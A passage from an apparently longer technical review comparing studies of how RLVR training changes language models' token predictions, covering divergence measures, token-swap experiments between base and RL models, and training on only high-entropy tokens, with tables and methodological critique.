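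Token predictions moved further from the base model throughout training. For a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen Pilot Team took answers from the final checkpoint, number 200, and measured how far each earlier checkpoint's predictions diverged from the base model's on that text. The largest 5% and 1% of divergences grew much faster than the rest. The set of high-divergence positions became more like the final set, slowly at first and then quickly near the end. Some of that late jump is unavoidable because the last checkpoint is compared with itself.

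### Counting changed first choices

Akgül and colleagues use a simpler measure. They had base models solve the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they compared this token with the RL model's most probable token. If the two differed, they counted the position as reranked when the RL model's token was among the base model's top five, and as shifted when it was further down.

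| Base model and training | Reranked | Shifted | Base entropy at reranked positions, relative to unchanged ones | Mean base rank of the RL model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 7.58 times | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 8.27 times | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 9.41 times | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 12.63 times | 2.25 |

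A reranked token has a rank of at least 2, so averages this close to 2 mean the RL model usually promoted the base model's second-ranked token.

Akgül and colleagues' table shows shifted positions for every model pair, although their abstract says the promoted token "always" lies within the base model's top five and their text reports zero shifted positions. These positions make up about 1% of all disagreements for the three GRPO models and 3% for the PPO model. At the PPO model's rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about one shifted position. The table therefore supports the claim that RLVR almost never promotes tokens from outside the base model's top five, but not the claim that it never does.

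The two Qwen2.5-7B models differ in the same way as DAPO and SimpleRL. The PPO model, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, had almost four times as many changed first choices as the GRPO model and twelve times as many shifted positions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.6% to 73.2%, about twice the gain of the GRPO model, which reached 65.6%. In both comparisons, the run that improved the model more also changed more predictions and more often used tokens that had low probability under the base model. Two comparisons with different training data and algorithms can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the lowest counts of changed predictions come from comparatively mild training.

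The entropy ratios also partly reflect how a change is defined. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, moving just over 0.01 from the first to the second reverses their order. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, reversing the order takes a shift of more than 0.49. Even an update that shifted the same amount of probability at every position would therefore reorder tokens mostly where the base model was uncertain.

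### Supervised fine-tuning as a yardstick

*Sparse but Critical* also measures JS divergence for a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, to see whether any further training leaves most predictions in place. Its predictions changed at many more positions than the DAPO model's, and by larger amounts. Divergence was higher throughout the answer, with a similar peak at the start. At high-divergence positions, the fine-tuned model more often promoted tokens outside the base model's top three and tokens with a low base probability.

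Two other studies found similar results. *SRFT* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that reinforcement learning changed most token probabilities only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed them much more. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) made the same comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematical reasoning, and the reinforcement-learning version had a consistently lower KL divergence from the starting model. Predictable language therefore does not fully explain why models stay close to the base model after RLVR.

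How much of the contrast comes from the training method is harder to establish. In *Sparse but Critical*, the supervised model made five passes over 42,000 answers from a collection written by DeepSeek-R1. A model trained to imitate those answers has to change its predictions wherever DeepSeek-R1's phrasing, checking and formatting differ from its own. RLVR trains on text the model wrote, so the model doesn't have to learn another model's style. The choice of training text also affects the measurement, because each comparison uses the trained model's own answers. The supervised model's answers resemble DeepSeek-R1's, so they are probably less predictable to the base model. The Qwen Pilot Team acknowledges that this may partly explain why the supervised model's changes were so often at positions where the base model was uncertain.

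When the team compared the models' weights, it controlled for the amount of training by using equally large datasets and the same number of steps. Supervised fine-tuning still changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B 6.9 times as much. The amount of training therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, but the source of the text still might. A better test would fine-tune the base model on its own correct answers and measure the divergence again. If the changes were then as sparse as after RLVR, the density would come from training on text the model didn't write. If they were still dense, it would come from supervised training itself, which pushes every supplied token toward a probability of 1 whether or not it helped to solve the problem.

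### The direction of a change

JS divergence measures how far two distributions lie apart but not which tokens gained. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), also from the Qwen Pilot Team, adds the direction with a signed log-probability difference:

$$\Delta \log p(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

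Here $x$ is the problem and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the text. The signed difference is positive if training made that token more probable and negative if it made it less probable. If training changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the JS divergence is 0.10 whichever token the text contains, but the signed difference is +0.59 for the first and −1.61 for the second.

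The team computed several measures for three RL models, two trained from Qwen2.5-32B and one from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Unlike the studies above, this one used answers to the AIME 2024 problems from both each RL model and its base model. Most values of every measure were near zero. The histograms of entropy and KL divergence looked nearly identical whichever model had written the text. The signed difference had a long positive tail on the RL model's text and a long negative tail on the base model's.

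That separation is partly built into the measure. The signed difference at a position, averaged over tokens drawn from the RL model, equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \parallel \pi_{\text{base}})$, which can't be negative. Its average over tokens drawn from the base model equals $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \parallel \pi_{\text{RL}})$, which can't be positive. In the example the two averages are +0.37 and −0.51. Any two models that differ would separate in this way, whether or not one of them reasons better. The histograms of entropy and unsigned divergence are more informative. They are similar for both kinds of text, which means both contain about the same mix of certain and uncertain positions, and of positions where the models agree and disagree. A reader therefore can't tell from those measures alone which model wrote an answer.

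The signed difference is useful for labeling individual tokens. The tokens with the largest increases included words for steps in a solution, such as "combine", "break" and "simplify", and words such as "wait", "think" and "step". They tended to have low probabilities in the base model, because a token that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 on this scale. But they remained comparatively improbable after training. RLVR can make a word several times as frequent without making it the most probable word at any position, and a count of changed first choices would not include this change.

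### Changed positions and uncertain positions

To test whether the same positions remain uncertain after training, Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with DAPO. They had the resulting RL model write 16 answers to each question in six sets of mostly mathematical problems. They then computed token entropy on these answers with the base model, the RL model and checkpoints in between, and marked the 20% of positions where each model was most uncertain. The base model and the RL model shared 86.67% of these positions, compared with the 20% expected from two random selections.

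The overlap with the base model shrank unevenly. It was still 98.7% at step 112, fell to 93% by step 160, stayed there until step 800 and had dropped to 87% by step 864. In a 10,000-token answer with the average overlap, training would replace about 267 of the 2,000 most uncertain positions with others.

This result shows that the location of uncertainty is stable, but the predictions themselves may still change. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the RL model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the entropy is identical although the first choice has changed. Some overlap would also appear between unrelated models, since any model finds the start of a sentence harder to predict than the end of a word. Without measuring that overlap, it is difficult to say how much of the 86.67% reflects the two models' shared origin. Wang and colleagues also found that average entropy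 rose most where the base model was already uncertain and barely changed where it was confident. They take this as further evidence that RLVR mainly adjusts the uncertain tokens.

Akgül and colleagues write that the RL model's changes fall exactly at high-entropy decision points, but *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO training also overrode confident predictions. Positions where the two models nearly agreed were mostly ones where the base model had been confident, as expected, but positions with a divergence above 0.1 covered a wide range of base entropy, including low values. The SimpleRL model's changes were more concentrated at uncertain positions. The pair of Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs links this difference to clipping, since the looser clipping limit produced a larger share of changes at positions with low base entropy.

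Training can change a confident prediction while leaving most of the old distribution in place. In the earlier low-entropy example, the base model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.02 and the leading token 0.97. If training raises "Wait" to 0.50 and lowers the leading token to 0.49, the JS divergence is 0.18, well above the threshold. But "Wait" was already the base model's second-ranked token, so the position would count as reranked, not shifted, under Akgül and colleagues' method.

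The two findings conflict less than their wording suggests, because changed positions can have high average entropy even if the base model was confident at many of them. Suppose an answer has 2,000 uncertain positions and 8,000 confident ones, and training changes 20% of the uncertain positions and 2% of the confident ones. Uncertain positions are then ten times as likely to change, yet 160 of the 560 changed positions, or 29%, are confident ones, and 1,600 of the 2,000 uncertain positions stay the same. Entropy would be a good predictor of where changes are more likely, but it would be wrong to equate the changed positions with the uncertain ones. The models also differ, since none of Akgül and colleagues' four RL models was trained with DAPO.

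The choice of measure also affects which tokens turn up. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* used entropy, KL divergence and the signed difference in turn to select about 8% of the base model's tokens for replacement by the DAPO model's. The replacements at high-entropy positions were often connecting words and other general vocabulary, such as "Thus", "need" and "can". Those chosen by divergence or by the signed difference included more mathematical symbols. (Whether such replacements raise accuracy is the subject of the token-swap experiments.)

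### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Text | Models | What counts as a change | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical* | RL model's answers to AIME 2024, top-p 0.7 | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | JS divergence not near zero | under 17% |
| *Sparse but Critical* | the same, from the SimpleRL model | Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleRL | JS divergence not near zero | under 2% |
| Akgül and colleagues | base model's answers to MATH-500, most probable token each time | four pairs, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | different first choice | 1.0% to 4.1% |
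| Wang and colleagues | RL model's answers to six problem sets, temperature 1 | Qwen3-14B, DAPO | position leaves the most uncertain 20% | 2.7% (13.3% of the 20%) |

These percentages can't be ranked because the same change can count in one row and not in another. If training moves a pair of probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the first choice changes, but the JS divergence is only 0.0002 and the entropy stays the same. If it moves them from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.99 and 0.01, the first choice stays the same, but the divergence is 0.17 and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. A count of changed first choices would include only the first case, while a threshold on JS divergence would include only the second.

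The studies also use different texts. AIME problems are harder than most of MATH-500 and need longer solutions, and the RL model's answers contain behavior that the base model's lack. A percentage also doesn't show how many predictions changed in an answer. At 2%, a 500-token solution has 10 changed positions and a 10,000-token solution has 200. Most predictions barely move under every measure in these studies, but none of the studies supports a single figure for how much RLVR changes.

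### Other models and subjects

The Qwen Pilot Team repeated its main measurements on Mistral-Small-24B and on Qwen3-8B, which it trained with DAPO for nearly twice as many steps as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The changes were again sparse and largest near the start and end of answers. The pattern is therefore not limited to Qwen models, although most of the evidence comes from them. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1.

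There is less evidence from outside mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* includes GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found similar sparsity for the DAPO model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* found that reinforcement learning produced the smaller shift on non-reasoning tasks as well. Both papers tested models trained on mathematics, so the results show that mathematical training has little effect on most predictions in other subjects, but not how much RLVR changes predictions when the training problems come from those subjects. One of Akgül and colleagues' four RL models, the Qwen3-4B one, was trained on several subjects, with a second model checking the answers. Its rerank rate of 2.29% was close to the others', but it was also tested on MATH-500. RLVR on programming, or on long tasks in which a model uses tools, could produce a different pattern.

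Longer training could also change these percentages, each of which describes a model at the point where its developers stopped training. In the DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, divergence from the base model was still rising at the last checkpoint, and in Wang and colleagues' run, the overlap of uncertain positions was still falling at step 1,360.

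## Intervention: swapping a few tokens between the two models

Comparing two models' predictions shows where RLVR changed them, but not whether the changes made the answers better, since some may only replace one synonym with another. Token swaps test this directly. One model writes an answer, a second model chooses the token at selected positions, and the researchers measure how often the final answer is correct.

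### The procedure

Call the model that writes most of the text the main model and the other one the helper. A program then builds the answer in a loop:

1. Both models compute their next-token distributions for the text so far.
2. A switching rule decides whether to swap. In *Sparse but Critical*, the program swaps when the JS divergence between the two distributions exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$.
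3. The program samples the next token from the helper at a swap and from the main model everywhere else.
4. It appends the token, and both models start again from the longer text.

The program can also limit the number of swaps to $k$. After the last swap, the main model finishes the answer alone, even if the two models later disagree strongly. When the base model is the main model, the experiment tests whether a few of the RL model's choices are enough to raise accuracy. Reversing the roles tests whether the RL model stays accurate when a few of its tokens are replaced with the base model's. Each swap replaces a single token but can change the rest of the answer, because the main model's later predictions depend on the changed text.

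### Swaps in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-32B and the two RL models trained from it, with thresholds between 0.03 and 0.1 and answers of at most 8,000 tokens. The table shows how many tokens had been changed when the main model roughly reached the helper's accuracy.

| Problems | RL model | Main model | Changed tokens per answer | Share of the answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
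|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% | below 4% |
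| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | below 4.5% |

It took many more swaps to transfer or erase the stronger DAPO model's gains than the SimpleRL model's. These counts exclude swaps where the helper drew the same token as the main model, so the 38 changed tokens in the first row came from 75 swaps, and the 280 in the third row from 410.

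Those 75 swaps covered 7.6% of an average answer, although fewer than 2% of positions in the SimpleRL model's own answers had a divergence clearly above zero. The share may be higher in the swap experiment because the base model wrote most of the text. Averaging over answers may also raise it, because a short answer, in which the divergent opening takes up a larger share, counts as much as a long one.

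On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 changed tokens scored slightly higher than the SimpleRL model. *Sparse but Critical* suggests that mixing the two models' tokens may avoid some of the RL model's failures. The difference could also be due to chance, because with 32 answers to each of 30 problems, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point.

As the budget grew, accuracy rose gradually in one direction and fell gradually in the other, and the first few swaps already had a measurable effect in both. The Qwen team concludes that each swap helps on average and that the gains are spread over many decisions. But a gradual curve doesn't show that every swap contributes. The average over hundreds of answers would also rise gradually if each answer had a single decisive swap whose position varied between answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of swaps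 from the effect of their position, because a budget of ten always covers the first ten high-divergence positions.

In the reverse direction, most of the inserted base tokens were plausible, and a human reader would consider some of them interchangeable with the RL model's tokens, but the answers still went wrong. The RL model may depend on those particular choices, or it may perform badly after any token it would rarely have written at that point. Inserting the RL model's own less likely choices at the same positions would distinguish between these explanations.

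The forward experiment has a control that inserts the DAPO model's tokens at random positions, and accuracy then rises much more slowly. Sparsity alone would produce most of this difference, because the two models agree at most positions. Most random swaps therefore change nothing, and swapping a random tenth of an answer corrects only about a tenth of the positions where the models disagree. The control rules out a general benefit from inserting the DAPO model's tokens regardless of position, but it doesn't show which of the high-divergence positions matter.

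### Results guaranteed by the method

Akgül and colleagues ran a simpler version on MATH-500. Both models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Wherever their top choices differed, the researchers replaced the base model's token with the RL model's. The base model then matched the RL model's accuracy exactly in all four model pairs. They conclude that a tiny set of token choices accounts for the RL model's entire advantage.

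The procedure guarantees the exact match. If the two models' top choices for the first token agree, the base model writes the RL model's token, and if they differ, the program inserts it. The same argument applies to every later token, so the finished text is the RL model's greedy answer, word for word. This assumes that the program also swaps at the rare positions where the RL model's choice lies outside the base model's top five. A main model that picked its tokens at random would score just as well but need far more swaps.

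The experiment can show only how many tokens are swapped, which Akgül and colleagues put at 1.0% to 4.1%. This is another count of the models' disagreements, not a measure of their effect. Akgül and colleagues give the same range for disagreements on the base model's own text, but the two shares could differ because the swap experiment uses the RL model's text.

The control uses the same positions but inserts a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens instead of the RL model's choice. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so departing from the base model's first choice is not enough to improve accuracy. But the control is weak, because the RL model's token was usually the base model's second choice, while a random draw from the top 20 will often make no sense in context. Always inserting the base model's second choice would be a fairer comparison.

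The most informative test inserts the RL model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeds 1.2 nats, roughly the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. It keeps the base model's token everywhere else, even where the two models disagree. This rule used the RL model for 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the RL model's accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter GRPO pair, came close for the PPO pair and gave large but incomplete gains for the other two. So the disagreements at positions where the base model was more confident made no difference to overall accuracy in the first pair, though some of them probably did in the other three.

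A weaker form of the same objection applies to *Sparse but Critical* when the budget is unlimited. At a threshold of zero, the program would swap wherever the distributions differ at all, and the mixture would be the RL model. At a higher threshold, the mixture stays close to it. For a switching rule based on KL divergence, the paper proves that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}} \parallel P_{\text{RL}}) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

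where $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{RL}}$ are the distributions over whole answers and $N_0$ is the number of positions without a swap. The proof uses the sum over positions from the previous section. Swapped positions contribute nothing to the sum, and every other position contributes at most $\varepsilon$.

This bound is too loose to guarantee equal accuracy. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 unswapped positions, it allows a divergence of 27 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence would have to be below 0.005 nats to guarantee that the two accuracies are within 5 percentage points. The actual divergence is probably far below the bound, because most unswapped positions contribute almost nothing.

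Equal accuracy with an unlimited budget is therefore expected, though not guaranteed. The same holds in reverse, since an RL model that takes the base model's token at every important disagreement behaves almost like the base model. This reasoning also applies to the paper's results on Mistral-Small-24B, where the forward threshold was only 0.002. Small budgets are more informative because the base model writes the rest of the answer alone after, for example, ten swaps, so any remaining gain shows that it could use the RL model's early token choices.

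*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most probable tokens differ and samples from the base model everywhere else. Because the models can still behave differently where it samples, the swaps aren't guaranteed to reproduce the RL model's output exactly. On 120 competition problems, the swaps raised accuracy from 10.00% to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the RL model. They recovered about nine-tenths of the gain by replacing about 4% of the tokens. On MATH-500, they recovered all of it.

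Swapping in about 250 tokens per answer from the RL model also nearly doubled the average length of the base model's answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The RL model alone averaged 6,504. Every answer with swapped tokens began with the same word, which therefore can't carry information about any particular problem, so at least this swap must work by setting a style or format. Starting the base model's answers with that word and making no other swaps would show how much of the gain it accounts for.

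### Which rule needs the fewest swaps

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares switching rules on AIME 2024, using three RL models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. The program draws a token from the base model, then decides whether to replace it with one drawn from the RL model. One rule replaces the token if the base model's entropy is high, another if the KL divergence is high, and a third if the signed log-probability difference is strongly negative, meaning training made that token much less probable.

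All three rules brought the base model to about the RL model's accuracy, at replacement rates between 5% and 30%. The signed difference needed the fewest replacements, followed by divergence and then entropy. Random replacement raised accuracy far more slowly. With the signed rule, the DAPO mixture scored 52.0% at a replacement rate of 8.8%, compared with 52.6% for the DAPO model itself. (*Sparse but Critical* reports 44.8% for that model, probably because it limited answers to 8,000 tokens instead of 20,000.) The 14-billion-parameter mixture scored 53.7% at a rate of 5.4%, compared with 54.6% for its RL model.

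Part of the signed rule's advantage is that it takes into account which token the base model drew, whereas the entropy and divergence rules depend only on the position. Take the earlier example in which the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the RL model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A divergence rule with a threshold below 0.10 makes a replacement every time. The signed rule replaces only the second token, so it acts half as often. It also makes the first token more likely than it is under the RL model. That token now appears whenever the base model draws it and in nine-tenths of the remaining cases, so its total probability is 0.95 rather than 0.9.

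Choosing positions by divergence worked better than choosing them by entropy, even though both rules describe only the position. An entropy rule wastes replacements on the many uncertain positions that training did not change and misses the confident ones that it did.

The researchers then tried going further than the RL model had. At the selected positions, they sampled each token with a probability proportional to

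$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t) \cdot \exp\big(\gamma\, \Delta \log p(y_t)\big)$$

which raises the tokens that training had promoted and lowers the ones it had suppressed. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example become about 0.92 and 0.08. The DAPO mixture did best with an even smaller push, $\gamma = 0.05$, which raised its accuracy to 55.4%, nearly three points above the RL model's. The other two mixtures did best with $\gamma = 0.1$ and gained about one point over their RL models. These are the best of ten settings per model, chosen on the same 30 problems, so they probably overstate the benefit. A smaller gain also appeared on Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science problems.

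The effect of swapping tokens varied by problem. Accuracy stayed at zero on some problems at every replacement rate. On most of the others, it rose and then fluctuated. On a few, it fell at first and recovered only after more replacements. The researchers found that in some of these cases, the RL model had inserted a token that the base model could not continue from coherently.

### A larger helper

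Shen and colleagues used a helper that was not trained from the main model. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the helper was Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, which has about 13 times as many parameters. The program swapped a token when the cross-entropy between the two models' distributions was above a fixed threshold and also high compared with the previous 64 tokens. This cross-entropy is the main model's entropy plus the KL divergence from the main model to the helper, so it combines uncertainty with disagreement. They set the threshold on grade-school problems and kept it for all six sets of mathematics problems.

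The results below are averages over the six sets. Pass@8 is the share of problems where at least one of eight sampled answers is correct.

| Set-up | Helper's share of tokens | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Swaps at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Helper writes only the opening | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Swaps at high disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
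| Swaps at high disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Swaps at high base entropy | about 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.6B reasoning model alone | none | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| 8B reasoning model alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

With the disagreement rule, the base model matched the reasoning model of its own size on pass@8 when the helper supplied 7% to 8% of the tokens. Shen and colleagues also attribute most of the gap between the two models to about 8% of tokens. At 13%, swaps turned 152 of 400 problems from unsolved to solved within eight attempts, and only 3 from solved to unsolved.

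One example is a word problem about a soccer match. The base model misread a clause, credited a team with half a goal and then repeated itself endlessly. In the guided run, the helper's tokens started a short check of that clause, and the base model then reached the right total.

The controls are stronger than in the other studies. Swapping tokens at 4% of positions, chosen by disagreement between the models, worked better than swapping 25% at random, so the choice of position matters. The opening-only control is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that a few early planning decisions steer the rest of the solution. In that control, the helper wrote an opening a quarter as long as its own full answer, which should include most of the early decisions, and the base model finished alone. The base model did worse than with 4% of swaps spread through the text, so it evidently needed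 help later on as well.

The size of the recovery depends on the metric and the model used for comparison. Shen and colleagues report that swapping 13% of tokens recovers 157% of the pass@8 gap to the 0.6B reasoning model. Measured against the 8B model that supplied the tokens, the same swap closes 86% of the gap in pass@8 and 61% of the gap in accuracy. Swapping 4% of tokens closes about 50% and 25% of those gaps, respectively. In a second experiment, they paired an 8B Llama model with a helper of the same size and measured the gap to the helper. Swapping 3% of tokens closed 21% of the pass@8 gap, and swapping 20% closed 91%.

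On 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, taking 5% of tokens from the helper raised the small model's accuracy from 22.5% to 37.1%. Its pass@8 rose from 78% to 88%, above the 8B model's 78%, but that comparison means little because eight random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time.

Using a larger model as the helper doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. A helper trained from the main model with RL differs from it only through that training, but an 8B model also has knowledge and skill that a 0.6B model never had, and its tokens can pass on both. The results suggest that they did, because with 13% of its tokens from the helper, the small model outscored the version of itself that had gone through reasoning training. The experiment shows that a weak model can benefit from occasional help, but it is not evidence that RLVR works by correcting the same few decisions.

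The difference between the helpers may also explain why results on entropy conflict. Choosing tokens by entropy was the least efficient rule in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates*, but with the 8B helper, swapping 8% of tokens by entropy worked better than swapping 13% by disagreement. A much stronger model is likely to improve almost any choice the small one is unsure about, while an RL model can improve only the choices that its training changed.

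### What the helper contributes

A helper can contribute a lot even when it swaps only a few tokens. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A helper with the answer key could let the base model write thousands of tokens of nonsense, then supply the digits of the final answer and raise accuracy to 100%. It would have changed well under 1% of the text, and the base model's reasoning would be no better.

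An RL model processes the entire text so far before choosing each token, so a swapped token can carry the result of a calculation that the base model would have got wrong, even though the RL model has no answer key. The early gains in the budget experiments are evidence against the idea that swaps only supply the final answer, because the first few swaps come long before it. Of the helper tokens that Shen and colleagues could classify, one third were planning words such as "wait" and "suppose", a much higher share than in ordinary text, and two thirds were numbers, operators, variables and similar symbols. An experiment that allowed swaps only at words, and never at digits or in the final answer, would show how much of the gain comes from changing the direction of the argument.

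The swaps show that when the RL model chooses the tokens at the selected positions, the base model can write the rest of a solution that it would usually have failed to find. They do not show that the base model could make those choices itself. Under a divergence rule, the program has to run the RL model at every position, even where it swaps nothing. The entropy rule selects positions without the RL model, but the RL model still chooses the tokens. With two plausible tokens at each of 20 positions, there are about a million combinations. Many of them may lead to a correct answer, but the experiment doesn't show how many, or how often the base model would find one alone.

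A short list of swaps also doesn't show that the computation behind each choice is simple. In another experiment, which bears on this more directly, Akgül and colleagues froze the base model, added a small set of trainable weights (a LoRA adapter), and trained them to imitate the RL model's predictions on answers to 100 problems. Adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model matched the RL model's accuracy on MATH-500 and on a set of grade-school problems. For the smallest base model, an adapter with 0.04% as many parameters came within about one percentage point.

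The adapter result makes it unlikely that the RL model relies on large new mechanisms, since a small correction to the base model's weights can reproduce the RL model's scores. It is weaker evidence of how the base model could have acquired that correction, because the adapter learned from the RL model's own predictions. A small change in weights can also have complicated effects. The adapter alters the attention layers, which combine information from earlier in the text, and it acts at every position, including the many where the next token stays the same.

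## Selective training: learning only from the uncertain tokens

Token swaps start from an existing RL model, whereas selective training tests which tokens a base model has to learn from during RL. The model writes whole answers and the program scores them as usual, but only some of the tokens count in the update. If the model improves as much as it does when every token counts, the direct contribution of the excluded tokens wasn't necessary.

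### The top 20%

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained each model once on all tokens and once on only the 20% where it was most uncertain. The second objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i \sum_t \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]\,\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

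The indicator $\mathbb{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]$ is the only new part. It equals 1 if the token's entropy reaches the cutoff $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so tokens below the cutoff drop out of the loss. The program sets $\tau$ separately for each batch so that a fifth of the tokens qualify, even if entropy falls during training. The program still computes the advantage from the whole answer.

| Base model | Problems | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% |
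|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 63.5% | 9,644 | 12,198 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 45.6% | 56.7% | 9,037 | 11,842 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 7,945 | 11,814 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 38.1% | 42.9% | 7,057 | 12,060 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 34.6% | 6,885 | 9,494 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 25.4% | 26.3% | 5,916 | 8,120 |

Across six sets of problems, the average gain was 4.1 percentage points for the largest model, 3.0 for the middle one and 0.5 for the smallest. With 16 answers to each of 30 AIME problems, random variation in the sampled answers adds a standard error of at most 2.3 points to a score, which is too small to explain the gains at 32 billion parameters. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the table gives one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs.

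The selectively trained models also wrote longer answers at every size. Length alone doesn't raise accuracy, since the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME answers grew by more than a third and its scores hardly changed. In the larger models, though, the extra length may help produce the gain. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit on the 32-billion-parameter model's answers from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its AIME 2024 score rose further, to 68.1%.

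They then varied the share of tokens used for training. The 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well with the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens where it was most uncertain. In the two larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. Another run trained the smallest model on only the 80% of tokens where it was most confident. Accuracy fell far below that of full training, even though this run used four times as many tokens as the top-20% run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the uncertain tokens help the model explore, because the top-20% runs also kept the highest policy entropy.

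The benefit carried over from mathematics to programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the 32-billion-parameter models that had learned mathematics from only the most uncertain 10% or 20% of tokens beat the one that had learned from all of them. Llama-3.1-8B, which is outside the Qwen family, solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B. Selective training then beat full training on AIME 2024, but they call this result less convincing because both scores were so low.

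Using one entropy cutoff for the whole batch also changes how much weight each answer gets in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, found that average entropy varies widely between answers, and that a batch-wide 80th-percentile cutoff can select as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy answer. Their method instead ranks tokens within each answer. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compared tokens from right and wrong answers during training. The two groups had nearly identical entropy in the low range, but tokens from wrong answers were more common in the high range. A batch-wide cutoff therefore probably gives more weight to wrong answers than training on all tokens does, and some of the gain could come from that shift rather than from the choice of positions.

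### A masked token can still change

The mask in Wang and colleagues' experiment removes tokens from the loss, but training can still change the predictions at those positions because the same weights produce every prediction. Their result therefore doesn't show that RLVR needs to change only a fifth of the model's predictions.

The last layer of the model is enough to show this. It multiplies a vector of features $h$, which summarizes the text so far, by a matrix of weights to get the scores of all tokens. Suppose the program takes one small step of size $\eta$ on token $o$ at an uncertain position $u$. The scores at a masked position $m$ then change by

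$$\Delta z_m = \eta\,\hat{A}\,(h_u \cdot h_m)\,(e_o - p_u)$$

where $p_u$ is the next-token distribution at $u$ and $e_o$ is a vector with a 1 for token $o$ and 0 for every other token. Only if the two feature vectors are at right angles does the masked position stay as it was. The earlier layers share their weights across positions too, which adds further side effects.

At the earlier low-entropy position, the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.02, and the mask would leave the position out of the loss. If rewarded uses of "Wait" elsewhere raise the word's score here by 1, its probability rises to 0.053. In a solution with 50 such positions, the chance of writing "Wait" at least once then rises from 64% to 93%, even though the loss never included any of them.

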